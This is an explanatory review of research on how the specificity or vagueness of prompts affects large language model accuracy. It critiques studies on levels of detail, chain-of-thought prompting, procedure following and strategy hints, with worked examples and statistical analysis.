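# How specific or vague prompts affect the performance of large language models

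## What it means for a prompt to be specific or vague

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a large language model as input for a task. It can be one question or several pages of instructions, documents and examples. In many products, the developer also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every user's request, so the user sees only part of what the model receives. Prompt specificity is how much all this text states about the task rather than leaving the model to infer. "Write something about dogs" is vague, while "Write a 200-word leaflet for new owners on how often to worm a puppy" is much more specific, though it still leaves open the country, the breed and the tone.

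Why this should matter follows from how the models work. A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) sets out formally. With z for the prompt and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer x:

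p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | z, x₁) × p(x₃ | z, x₁, x₂) × …

Because the prompt z appears in every factor, rewriting it shifts the odds of every answer the model could give, even though the model itself stays the same. A vague prompt tends to spread the probability over answers to several tasks. Adding detail moves the probability towards answers to one of them, though not always the one the writer intended.

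Leaving a detail out of a prompt is harmless if the detail doesn't matter, such as the tone of a leaflet when nobody cares about it. Underspecification is the harmful kind of omission, where a prompt leaves out something that matters, so that several incompatible outputs would all fit it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in much this way.

### Five kinds of detail

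Experiments often measure a prompt's detail on a single scale from low to high. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports results for 20 models at five levels of detail. Scores rose up to the middle level and then flattened, and human-style quality ratings fell by 3.7% at the top level. But the top level also added worked examples, so a single scale cannot show whether the fall came from the examples or from the amount of detail.

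It is more useful to ask what kinds of detail a prompt contains, and five matter here: the facts needed to solve the task, the criteria for a good answer, the procedure to follow, the output format, and worked examples. Practitioners write prompts in roughly these parts. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) examined 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and found background context in 56% of them, an output format or style in 40%, constraints on the answer in 36%, steps to follow in 28%, and examples in 20%. Nearly all the rest of a typical template is the request itself, which *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the directive.

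Two small tasks show what each kind does. The vague version of the first is "A jacket is 25% off and I have a 10% voucher. What do I pay?" and that of the second is "I have a job offer. Should I take it?" Both contain a clear request, which the additions below do not change.

| Kind of detail | Added to the sum | Added to the job question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The full price is £80, and the voucher comes off the sale price. | It pays 15% more, but it is in another city and my partner works here. |
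| Criteria | The answer must be exact to the penny. | What matters most to me is time with my children. |
| Procedure | Work out the sale price, then apply the voucher. | List the advantages and drawbacks, then weigh them. |
| Format | Reply with the number only. | Reply with yes or no and one sentence. |
| Examples | A £40 shirt at 50% off, with the same voucher, costs £18. | Here is some advice that my sister found useful about an offer of hers. |

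Without the price, the sum has no correct answer in pounds. Adding the price alone leaves two possible answers, because the shop might take the voucher off the sale price (£54) or add the two discounts together (£52). If the prompt also says that the voucher comes off the sale price, £54 is the only correct answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition that a question has a missing premise if the full set of premises yields exactly one valid answer and removing one premise yields none or several. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) distinguishes this from a missing goal, where the prompt supplies numbers but no question.

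Unlike the facts, the prescribed steps affect only how likely the model is to reach the correct answer, not which answer is correct. If the prompt keeps the facts but omits the line about working out the sale price first, the answer is still £54. Chain-of-thought prompting aims to make a correct answer more likely by getting the model to write out intermediate steps, either with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or by showing it worked solutions. Once the model has written "sale price: £60", that line is part of the text from which it computes the next tokens, so the remaining sum is easier. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering without being told to, so prescribed steps may well be redundant for these models.

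*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways a model can respond to a missing price: invent a value silently, state an assumption and answer on that basis, decline, give a formula ("67.5% of the full price"), or ask. Tong, Zhang and colleagues rank asking highest and silent invention lowest. Ordinary training can make a model worse at handling missing information. When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding only correct answers to complete problems, its score for handling incomplete ones fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Fan and colleagues saw something similar after deleting one number from each of 582 school sums. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, noticed the gap and withheld an answer in 47% of cases. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 17%, and wrote on average more than two and a half times as much as it did on the intact sums. Both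 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but reasoning still cannot recover a price that nobody supplied.

A specific detail can change a model's answer even when nothing supports it. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to arithmetic problems that could not be answered as written. One model said it could not determine the total when told that the seller was born in Ohio, but calculated 42 dollars without comment when told that he sold each item for 3 dollars. Adding a usable number like this made four small models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to flag the question as unanswerable. Madiraju grants that it is reasonable for a model to accept a price from the person asking, but a specific prompt that contains a wrong price will then tend to get an exact but incorrect total.

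The other additions help less with the calculation. The criterion adds almost nothing, because £54 is already exact. "Reply with the number only" makes the answer easier for a program to read, but may reduce accuracy if it stops the model from writing out the steps. The shirt example turns a zero-shot prompt (one without worked examples) into a few-shot prompt (one with some), but adding more shirt examples would not supply the jacket's price. According to Jurafsky and Martin, such examples mainly demonstrate the task and the form of the output, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

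Unlike the sum, the job question has no single correct answer. The facts rule out some bad advice, such as ignoring the partner's job, but two sensible friends who knew all of them could still disagree. Criteria matter more here than in the sum because they settle what would make one piece of advice better than another. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) raises the same difficulty for scoring such answers, since a judgement of quality can be arbitrary without the user's background and preferences. If the procedure is to list advantages and drawbacks, the answer is less likely to skip something obvious, but also less likely to raise a third option, such as asking the new employer for two days a week at home. A yes-or-no format leaves out the conditions on which good advice often depends. If the sister's advice was to stay put, the example may tilt the answer the same way.

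The kinds also overlap. "Work out the sale price, then apply the voucher" is a procedure, but it also supplies a fact about how the discounts combine. If a researcher adds that line to a problem that lacked this fact and accuracy rises, the gain may have little to do with prescribing steps. Format instructions can also specify content. Mao and colleagues compared prompts that merely requested JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, with prompts that named and described every field. On a five-point scale, the scores for keeping to the format rose from just over 3 to about 4.9 for the two models they tested. The content scores also rose, from 3.7 to 4.5 for one model and from 3.5 to 4.5 for the other, presumably because describing a field specifies what belongs in it.

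### Length and wording

Specific prompts are usually longer, but length is a poor definition of specificity. "£80, 25% off, then 10% off that: final price?" is short and complete. Adding a paragraph about how long someone has been looking for a jacket would make the prompt longer without adding anything needed for the calculation. Length is still a decent rough guide. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) uses it as a baseline for testing an estimate of specificity learned from data, and calls it a strong baseline, though the learned estimate did better on two collections of prompts. The difference between length and specificity is clearer in *When More Words Say Less* (2026), which studies image descriptions rather than prompts. Descriptions of equal length differed in specificity depending on whether the instruction was to be concise or to stay under a word limit.

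A prompt's wording can change without making the prompt more or less specific. "What do I pay?" and "How much will it cost me?" carry the same information, and a perfectly reliable model would respond to both in the same way. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) counts template changes and minor spelling errors as such rewording or reformatting. Any experiment that compares a vague prompt with a detailed one also changes the wording, so it needs a check that the wording alone did not produce the result.

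In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether rewording instructions affects performance even when the information stays the same. They split complete instructions into separate facts, reworded them and gave them to the model all at once as a bulleted list. Across 15 models, performance averaged 95% of that with the original instructions, though some of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) instead wrote ten wordings of a minimal prompt and ten of a fuller one to see how much results varied within each set. They argue that much of what researchers had attributed to prompt sensitivity was due to underspecification.

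### What the experiments measure

The most common measure of performance is average accuracy, the share of outputs that match the ground truth, which is the answer or label researchers score them against. For programming, the usual version is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first program passes all the tests.

An average can hide a lot, which is why some researchers also report the spread of accuracy across wordings. Suppose two prompts both average 70%. If rewording moves one between 68% and 72% and the other between 45% and 90%, a developer should prefer the first, even though the second has the better best case. The average can also stay still while individual answers change underneath it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and checked that the meaning survived. Accuracy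 typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points. Yet for up to 23% of questions the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings, because questions that a model newly got right offset others that it newly got wrong. (Laban and Hayashi measure a related spread, the gap between good and bad runs on one instruction. That captures randomness in the model's choice of tokens as well as any effect of wording.)

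Variety among outputs is how much a model's answers differ when it runs the same prompt many times. It is unwanted when the prompt asks for the price of a jacket, but someone who asks for twenty story ideas wants a lot of it. Faghih and colleagues accept that variation can be desirable in creative work. Concentrating probability on fewer answers can therefore improve results on one task and worsen them on another.

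When a task has no ground truth, researchers score quality by asking people or by using an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores the output of other models. Either kind of judge may work from a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. Researchers need to check LLM judges against human judgments. Yang and colleagues did this and found 95.6% agreement, but most of their requirements were narrow enough to mark as met or not met. Agreement is much harder to reach on questions such as whether job advice is wise.

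### The claim to be tested

A common view is that explicit guidance helps with rigid, procedural tasks, while interpretive tasks are better left open. *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) takes roughly this view and suggests that too much detail may constrain a model on subjective questions such as decisions. If so, in the two tasks above, prescribed steps should make £54 more likely, and similar steps should make the job advice worse or more uniform. This is plausible, but a fair test of the first prediction needs sums that already contain their facts. Otherwise, an improvement that came from supplying a missing price could be credited to the guidance. A test of the second needs to define "constrain", because advice can become more uniform without becoming worse, and an experiment that measures only accuracy would miss that change.

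## Thirty reasoning tasks at three levels of detail

Kim's *DETAIL Matters* (December 2025) tests the claim more directly than most studies. Kim had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 30 reasoning tasks, six in each of five categories: mathematics, logic, code, commonsense and decision-making. GPT-4 then rewrote each task twice to make it vaguer, giving three levels of detail. GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025), answered the prompts. Kim used four prompting strategies, including a plain baseline, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency (the model answers several times and the most common answer counts). An older model, GPT-3.5, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, so a correct reply in different words could still score.

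With the baseline strategy, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 on the vague prompts to 0.83 on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 0.34 to 0.68. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency recovered some of the accuracy lost on vague prompts. Detail raised accuracy by 0.47 in mathematics, 0.36 in logic and 0.29 in code, but by only 0.08 in commonsense and 0.02 in decision-making, where accuracy went from 0.52 to 0.55 to 0.54 as detail increased.

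Kim's hypothesis is that accuracy is a function of specificity, and that each task has its own function. If s is the specificity of the prompt and t the task, then

accuracy = fₜ(s)

and the slope of fₜ is the change in accuracy from making the prompt slightly more specific. The slope can be positive, zero or negative. A sum might have a steep upward line, while a question of judgement might have one that flattens and then turns down as the detail starts to get in the way.

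The claim that each task responds to detail in its own way rules out very little, because almost any set of results would fit it. It becomes testable when paired with the prediction that more detail improves performance on procedural tasks, and improves it less, or reduces it, on interpretive ones. The mathematics and logic results fit the first part of this prediction. The evidence on the second part is the decision-making results, where performance rose by 0.03 and then fell by 0.01 as detail increased.

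### Perplexity as a measure of specificity

Kim needed some check that the rewritten prompts really were less specific, and used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a prompt of n tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ it is

perplexity = [p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × … × p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity averaged 45.7 for the detailed prompts, 30.3 for the middle ones and 18.9 for the vague ones. One would expect roughly this pattern if the rewriting replaced particular names and quantities with generic phrases, which are easier to guess.

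But a text can be hard to predict without being specific. Spelling mistakes, for example, raise perplexity without adding information about the task. Conversely, "Let's think step by step" prescribes a procedure but is easy for a model to predict because the phrase is so common.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) had earlier used perplexity for a different purpose in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, as a sign of how familiar a model is with the language of a prompt. They wrote a few prompts for each task, expanded most sets to 100 or more by automatic paraphrase and translation, and tested them on the models OPT and Bloom. Prompts with lower perplexity usually performed better. On one news classification task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for the largest OPT model was −0.77, but on film reviews the correlation was weak and sometimes positive.

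In Kim's study, the prompts with the highest perplexity did best, whereas Gonen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as perplexity fell. Both findings can be right, because Gonen and colleagues compared different wordings of one request, while Kim's rewriting removed content. Still, since the relationship reversed between the two experiments, perplexity is measuring something other than specificity. Kim seems to accept this and lists better-founded measures, such as entropy and information density, as future work.

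### Lost guidance or lost facts

The rewriting instructions told GPT-4 to remove "guidance and constraints", but a constraint in an arithmetic problem is often a fact needed to solve it. For example, "The voucher comes off the sale price" could easily count as a constraint, and without it the jacket could cost either £54 or £52.

If the vague mathematics prompts lost such facts, much of the gain of 0.47 came from restoring them rather than from guidance. The scoring would also be unfair to a careful model, because "it depends how the discounts combine" does not match a reference answer of £54. Few models would have been that careful, though. The reasoning models in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* asked for missing information in only about half of cases, even when the prompt explicitly encouraged them to. When they did ask, most of their questions identified the missing information.

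Some evidence suggests that the vague prompts often kept the necessary facts. GPT-4 still matched the reference answer on 60% of them, which would be hard if most had become unanswerable. Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency also helped on vague prompts, and neither can supply a missing number (although a model may sometimes guess the usual one). So part of the gain probably comes from guidance, but Kim's design does not show how large that part is. The same problem affects the other two categories with large gains, since a logic puzzle can lose a premise and a programming task can lose a rule about unusual inputs.

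Experiments on chain-of-thought prompting in arithmetic come closer to separating the two, because they typically keep the problem the same and change only the instruction or the examples.

### Decisions with one correct answer

The decision-making result has a different problem. Kim scored these tasks, like all the others, against one correct answer. If that answer were "take it" in the earlier job-offer example, every other answer would be wrong, and a strict judge would reject even "take it if they allow two days a week at home."

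Scoring of this kind shows whether a prompt leads the model to the reference answer, but not whether it narrowed the model's interpretation. Suppose vague prompts lead to the reference answer in half of all runs and to various other answers in the rest, while detailed prompts lead to the same answer in every run of a given task, matching the reference on half of the tasks. Accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, even though the detailed prompts have removed all variety within each task. Accuracy would also stay flat if the extra detail had no effect on the answers.

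Decision-making accuracy was 0.02 higher with detailed prompts than with vague ones, so Kim's figures show at most that detail did not help much, not that it did harm. Too much detail may constrain a model on subjective questions, but the evidence for this is a fall in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.54. Experiments on text classification test interpretation with better controls.

### How much thirty tasks can show

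Kim gives no confidence intervals, and with 30 tasks they would be wide. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it usually makes the intervals too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among other alternatives.

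GPT-4's baseline scores correspond to 18 correct answers out of 30 with the vague prompts (95% Wilson interval 42% to 75%) and 25 with the detailed ones (66% to 93%). The overlap between the intervals is weak evidence either way because the same 30 tasks appear at each level, so a paired comparison would be fairer. If GPT-4 gained seven tasks and lost none, a simple sign test shows that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If it gained nine and lost two, the figure is about 7%. Telling which case is closer would require the result for each task. The gain for o3-mini is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

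The category results are much less certain because each category has only six tasks. Bowyer and colleagues also argue that researchers should analyze distinct sub-tasks separately rather than rely on the size of the whole test. Three correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even if Kim's category figures pool both models and all four strategies, each category has 48 answers at each level, so a difference of 0.02 is a single answer. The contrast between mathematics and decision-making is large enough to be suggestive, but each category's 48 answers would still come from only six tasks.

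The figures also have problems. The five categories are the same size, so the average of their gains should equal the overall gain. That average is 0.24, while the baseline gains were 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for o3-mini, or 0.29 on average. GPT-4's gain is close, but the category figures do not reproduce its baseline row, any other row of the main results or the overall averages. Scores of 0.34 and 0.68 are also impossible on 30 tasks marked simply right or wrong, since ten correct answers would give 0.33 and twenty would give 0.67. Partial credit or a different number of runs, for example, might explain the discrepancies. Without an explanation, readers cannot trace the category gains back to the main results, and the whole contrast between procedural and interpretive tasks depends on those gains.

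The scores for o3-mini are also odd, because it did worse than the older GPT-4 in Kim's study, even on the detailed prompts. OpenAI described o3-mini as particularly strong in science, mathematics and coding, and reported that it scored 83.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition at its highest effort setting. GPT-4 wrote the tasks, which may have favoured its own way of answering, and the judge may have had trouble with o3-mini's style. Kim also reports a temperature setting, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, for both models. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3-mini "Unsupported parameter"*, o3-mini does not accept that setting, so the runs probably differed somewhat from the description.

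All this weakens Kim's conclusion that smaller models gain more from detail. The comparison involves one model of each size, and the smaller one is also a reasoning model, so they differ in more than size.

Kim acknowledges many of these limits and asks readers to treat the differences as directional rather than conclusive, because a shortage of money and computing power ruled out repeated runs. Kim also notes that no person checked the prompts or the answers, that nobody had validated the GPT-3.5 judge, which might prefer certain phrasings, and that real users are usually vague by accident rather than by design.

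The models are also old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, presumably because it had already shut them down. This makes the study difficult to repeat exactly, but repeating it with current models would be more useful anyway, ideally with several hundred tasks and a record of what each rewrite removed.

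### Two searches for an ideal level of detail

Under Kim's hypothesis, each task can have its own curve. Two other authors looked for a level of specificity at which models do best across tasks.

In *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, Schreiter (2024) varied how specific the words in questions were, rather than how much information the questions contained. A program replaced a third, two-thirds or all of the replaceable nouns in a question with less specific, moderately specific or more specific alternatives, and did the same for verbs. The alternatives came from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to particular, with "dog" above "poodle". Each word's specificity score depended mainly on its depth in this hierarchy, but also on how many narrower words were beneath it and how many meanings it had. Schreiter tested four models on exam questions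 in science, law and medicine, on doctoral-level science questions and on school arithmetic.

More specific words did not generally help. Of the 24 correlations between specificity and performance, five were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. All five were negative. Three came from replacing verbs in the arithmetic problems, which might seem to show that specific wording harms procedural tasks, contrary to the common view.

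The likelier explanation is that the replacements damaged the questions. In a small check, the model that chose each word's intended meaning was wrong 21% of the time. One legal question about a dog breeder originally ended "What legal theory would be best applicable to decide this case?" In the most specific version, it became "What legal atomism would be best applicable to decide this humiliation?" Accuracy also fell when the replacements were vaguer, so the cause is probably the replacement itself. The largest drop for Mistral-Large 2, the biggest of the four models, came when the program replaced every noun with a less specific one.

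Schreiter nevertheless reports that the models perform best when specificity is between about 17.7 and 19.7 for nouns and between 8.1 and 10.6 for verbs. Schreiter found these ranges by plotting the number of correct answers against the specificity of the prompts and looking for the peak, without dividing by the number of questions at each score. Suppose 100 questions have a score of 18 and a model answers 50 of them correctly, while 20 questions have a score of 22 and it answers 18 of those correctly. The peak is at 18, although accuracy is 50% there and 90% at 22.

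Schreiter's other results suggest that this is what happened. When the program made the prompts more specific, the supposed optimum rose too. For Granite-13B, the best noun score was 17.2 when the program replaced a third of the nouns with vaguer ones, and 22.0 when it replaced all of them with more specific ones. A real optimum should stay roughly the same whichever prompts are tested, so a peak that shifts with the prompts mostly reflects how specific those prompts were.

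Mikinka (2025), in *Universal Conditional Logic*, makes a bolder claim. The paper proposes a formal language for prompts, in which blocks of instructions apply only if certain keywords appear in the input, and it does report one fairly solid result. Across 11 models, a prompt in this language used 29.8% fewer tokens on average than the original prompt, and every model showed a reduction. But Mikinka also claims that quality Q depends on a specification level S, between 0 and 1, as follows:

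Q(S) = S / 0.509, if S is at most 0.509

Q(S) = 1 − 4(S − 0.509)², if S is above 0.509

Quality should therefore rise steadily until S reaches 0.509 and then fall. This prediction would be useful if it were true.

Mikinka tested five versions of the prompt, with S at 0.30, 0.35 (twice), 0.38 and 0.40. All are below 0.509, so no measurement supports the peak or the decline after it. The formula predicts that the version at 0.40 should be the best of the five, but it was by far the worst, with an observed quality of 0.023 against a prediction of 0.784. Mikinka calls this a catastrophic case of over-specification, although by the formula the prompt was not specific enough. Mikinka leaves this version out when calculating the average error, which comes to 0.198. Including it raises the error to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1.

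The low score comes from a change of measure. Mikinka measures quality as the share of outputs that were valid JSON for the other four versions, but as the share with correct content for the version at 0.40. That version produced valid JSON in 84.1% of cases, compared with 72.7% for the version at 0.30, but its content was correct in only 2.3%. The failure was real, since the models tended to describe the task instead of doing it. However, it involved only one long prompt, and comparing its content score with the other versions' JSON scores gives little evidence of how quality varies with specification.

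The algebra does not produce 0.509 either, because the two halves of the formula meet at the same height wherever one puts the threshold. Mikinka then requires them to have the same slope at the threshold. This requirement fails, since the slope is about 1.96 on the left and 0 on the right, but the paper presents the result as confirming 1.96. All the data come from one task, turning mathematics into text for a speech program, and Mikinka acknowledges that the threshold may need to be estimated again for other tasks.

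## Arithmetic and mathematics with and without prescribed steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is a better test than Kim's rewrites of whether telling a model how to calculate helps, because it doesn't change the facts in the problem. It dates from 2022, when models usually answered immediately, whether right or wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), making models larger had not fixed this, but it helped to put worked solutions in the prompt, which the models imitated. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, credits Wei and colleagues with showing that written steps improve answers in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. Another team soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped on many problems, even though it contains no information about them.

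OpenAI had trained its o1 reasoning models by the end of 2024, and *Exstill* reports that every frontier model now reasons.

### Three small models on school problems

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old prompting techniques still help on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with about 1,300 test questions. The study used three small models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Mathstral-7B specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B is a general model that does well on reasoning tests, and Llama-3.1-8B is a general model with no particular training for reasoning.

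Each model received the problem alone, the problem with "Let's think step by step" already placed at the start of its reply, or one to sixteen worked examples followed by the problem. Some examples were solutions from the dataset, and others were correct solutions the model had written earlier. In the version reported below, the model wrote those solutions with the same opening phrase.

| Model | Bare problem | Step-by-step phrase | Best with dataset examples | Best with its own examples |
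|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

The phrase added 14.1 points to Llama's score but only 2.3 to each of the other two models' scores. Dataset examples helped Llama almost as much as the phrase did, but they lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. School arithmetic is among the most procedural tasks, so Mathstral's loss counts against the simple claim that explicit guidance helps with procedural work.

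One of Llama's answers shows what the phrase is good for. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre of it, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, which makes 15. Given only the problem, Llama began its reply with "16 liters", worked its way to 15, and then kept going until it had talked itself back to 16. Steps make the right answer more likely only if the model writes them before it commits itself, and the phrase puts them there. Mathstral wrote the steps first without any prompting and got 15. (Pushkin and colleagues picked this problem to bring out the contrast, and they note that Llama sometimes does better.)

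Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A worked example shows a model that steps come before the answer, but it also gives the model someone else's style to imitate, a format to keep to and an unrelated problem to read. The guidance helped Llama more than the distraction hurt it. Mathstral did not need the guidance, so the example only distracted it. Mathstral scored 83.6% with sixteen plain examples of its own, almost exactly its score on the bare problem, which suggests that the harm came from the unfamiliar style rather than the extra text.

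The evidence from Qwen is weaker than Pushkin and colleagues' text suggests. They write that Qwen's best score with dataset examples was 83.4%, 5.2 points below its score with the bare problem, but their table shows 87.6% with four examples, only one point below. The lower figure matches Qwen's best result under just one of the four combinations of prompting and scoring they tried. A one-point gap on 1,300 problems could easily be chance, so the evidence that worked examples lower the scores of models with good mathematical training comes mostly from Mathstral.

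They also predict that free-form answers will eventually beat even those prompted with the step-by-step phrase. That may happen, but in their results the phrase helped all three models.

### How a correct solution can score zero

To score solutions, Pushkin and colleagues extracted the final answers in two ways. One was a rule that looked for the dataset's answer marker, four hash signs followed by a number. The other was to ask the model for the final number alone after it had written its solution.

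With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% when asked for the number, although the solutions were the same. Under the rule, 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer, mostly because one example had not been enough to teach it the marker, four hash signs. With sixteen examples, Qwen scored 81.1% under the rule and 84.5% when asked for the number, slightly less than with one example. A researcher who had only the rule would have concluded that worked examples greatly improve Qwen's arithmetic, when they had mainly taught it to use the marker.

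An explicit instruction about the format fixed most of this. With one example and the instruction, Qwen scored 83.3% under the rule. But when asked for the number, it scored 83.4% with the instruction and 86.9% without it, so following the format may have led it to solve slightly fewer problems correctly. Llama gained 1.6 points in the same comparison, so the instruction does not lower every model's score.

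Any comparison between a vague prompt and a detailed one risks the same error. If the detailed prompt specifies the format that the scoring program depends on, measured accuracy will rise even if the model solves the same problems.

### Carrying out a stated procedure

"Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. A stated procedure removes that choice, so the model only has to do as it is told. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested how well models manage this as the procedure gets longer. Every problem supplies two numbers, x and y, and a list of operations on earlier results. Here is one of theirs, with x = 8 and y = 7:

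- S₁ = x = 8
- S₂ = y = 7
- S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 8 + 7 = 15
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 15 − 7 = 8
- S₅ = S₄ − S₂ = 8 − 7 = 1
- S₆ = S₄ − S₂ = 8 − 7 = 1
- S₇ = S₂ + S₅ = 7 + 1 = 8

The answer is the last value, 8. The fourth operation, which produces S₆, is irrelevant, but this isn't clear until the end. The only real difficulty is keeping track of which value is which.

Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 such problems, with between 5 and 95 operations, and tested 15 open models ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters on them. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 operations to 20% with 95. It also fell by about 24 points when operations could use values from up to seven steps back instead of the most recent one. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 60% across all the problems, and the worst, Mistral-7B, averaged 1.5%.

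Some decline is inevitable, because errors accumulate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the simplest version of the argument. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its chance of success drops to one half is then

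H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and about 693 if p is 0.999. A tiny improvement on each step therefore makes a very large difference to how long a procedure the model can follow.

Panda's averages do not fit this curve, though. An accuracy of 63% after five operations implies that p is about 0.91. With that value, almost no answers would be correct after 95 operations, but 20% were. The most likely reasons are that the averages combine very good and very bad models, and that many failures on short procedures had little to do with calculation.

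The prompt probably caused some of these errors. It tells the model to show every intermediate step, but also to output only the final answer between two tags, and it illustrates the format with the answer 42. On the problem above, Olmo-3-7B answered 42, presumably copied from the illustration, although it got 8 when it wrote out the steps. Mistral-7B answered 12, then correctly calculated 8, then gave 12 again, much as Llama did with the orange drink. The main score counts only the first tagged answer, so a model that followed the instruction to give only the answer was scored on arithmetic it had done without writing out the steps.

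The numbers also become unwieldy. In the procedures that use only multiplication, the median correct answer has 32 digits, and a model must match it to three decimal places. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was about 35 points higher than on multiplication and division. Unwieldy numbers therefore explain part of the fall from 63% to 20%, but not all of it, because on longer procedures the models also left out more of the steps, and the share of replies with any readable answer dropped by about 25 points.

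Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the prompt supplied all the facts and the whole plan. It contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, followed by a list of words, and the model had to look up each word's number and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in a single reply when it did not write out its steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 with reasoning switched on managed more than 2,100. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current figures are probably higher.

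They also inserted wrong totals into the conversation history and found that models without reasoning then made more mistakes on later turns than they did with a correct history. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models were mostly unaffected. A stated plan therefore helps a model much more if the model can reason through it, although such a model is also the most likely to find a plan without help.

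### Which strategies a given model can use

In competition mathematics, by contrast, the difficulty is often in finding an approach. Here the prescribed steps are usually a hint, such as to set up coordinates or look for similar triangles. The strategies that appear most often in correct solutions might seem likely to make the best hints.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that this is a poor guide. They separate how often a strategy appears in successful solutions from what they call its executability, which is whether suggesting it to a particular model makes that model more likely to succeed. For a strategy s, a problem x, a model m and a fixed way of prompting and running the model π, they define the usefulness of the hint as

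U(s | x; m, π) = the probability that m solves x when given s under π

The important letter is m. The same correct and relevant hint can help one model and do nothing for another.

Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They extracted the strategies from both solutions and gave them one at a time to two small reasoning models. Popular strategies did not reliably help. Hints to split a problem into cases or use coordinates tended to work better when they came from a model's solution, while hints about similar triangles or prime factors tended to work better when they came from a person's. Liang and colleagues suggest that human hints help when the model has missed the structure of a problem, and that model-derived hints help when the work consists of many explicit calculations.

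They then built a system that predicts which hints a given model can use and supplies up to five. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, the system raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 67.33% to 74.00%. Retrieving hints by their similarity in meaning to the problem gave only 68.00%. A single worked example changed the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B by less than half a percentage point on each of three problem sets. The AIME gain is ten more correct answers out of 150, over five runs of 30 problems, so I would not put much weight on its exact size. But accuracy also rose for all the other models and problem sets they tried.

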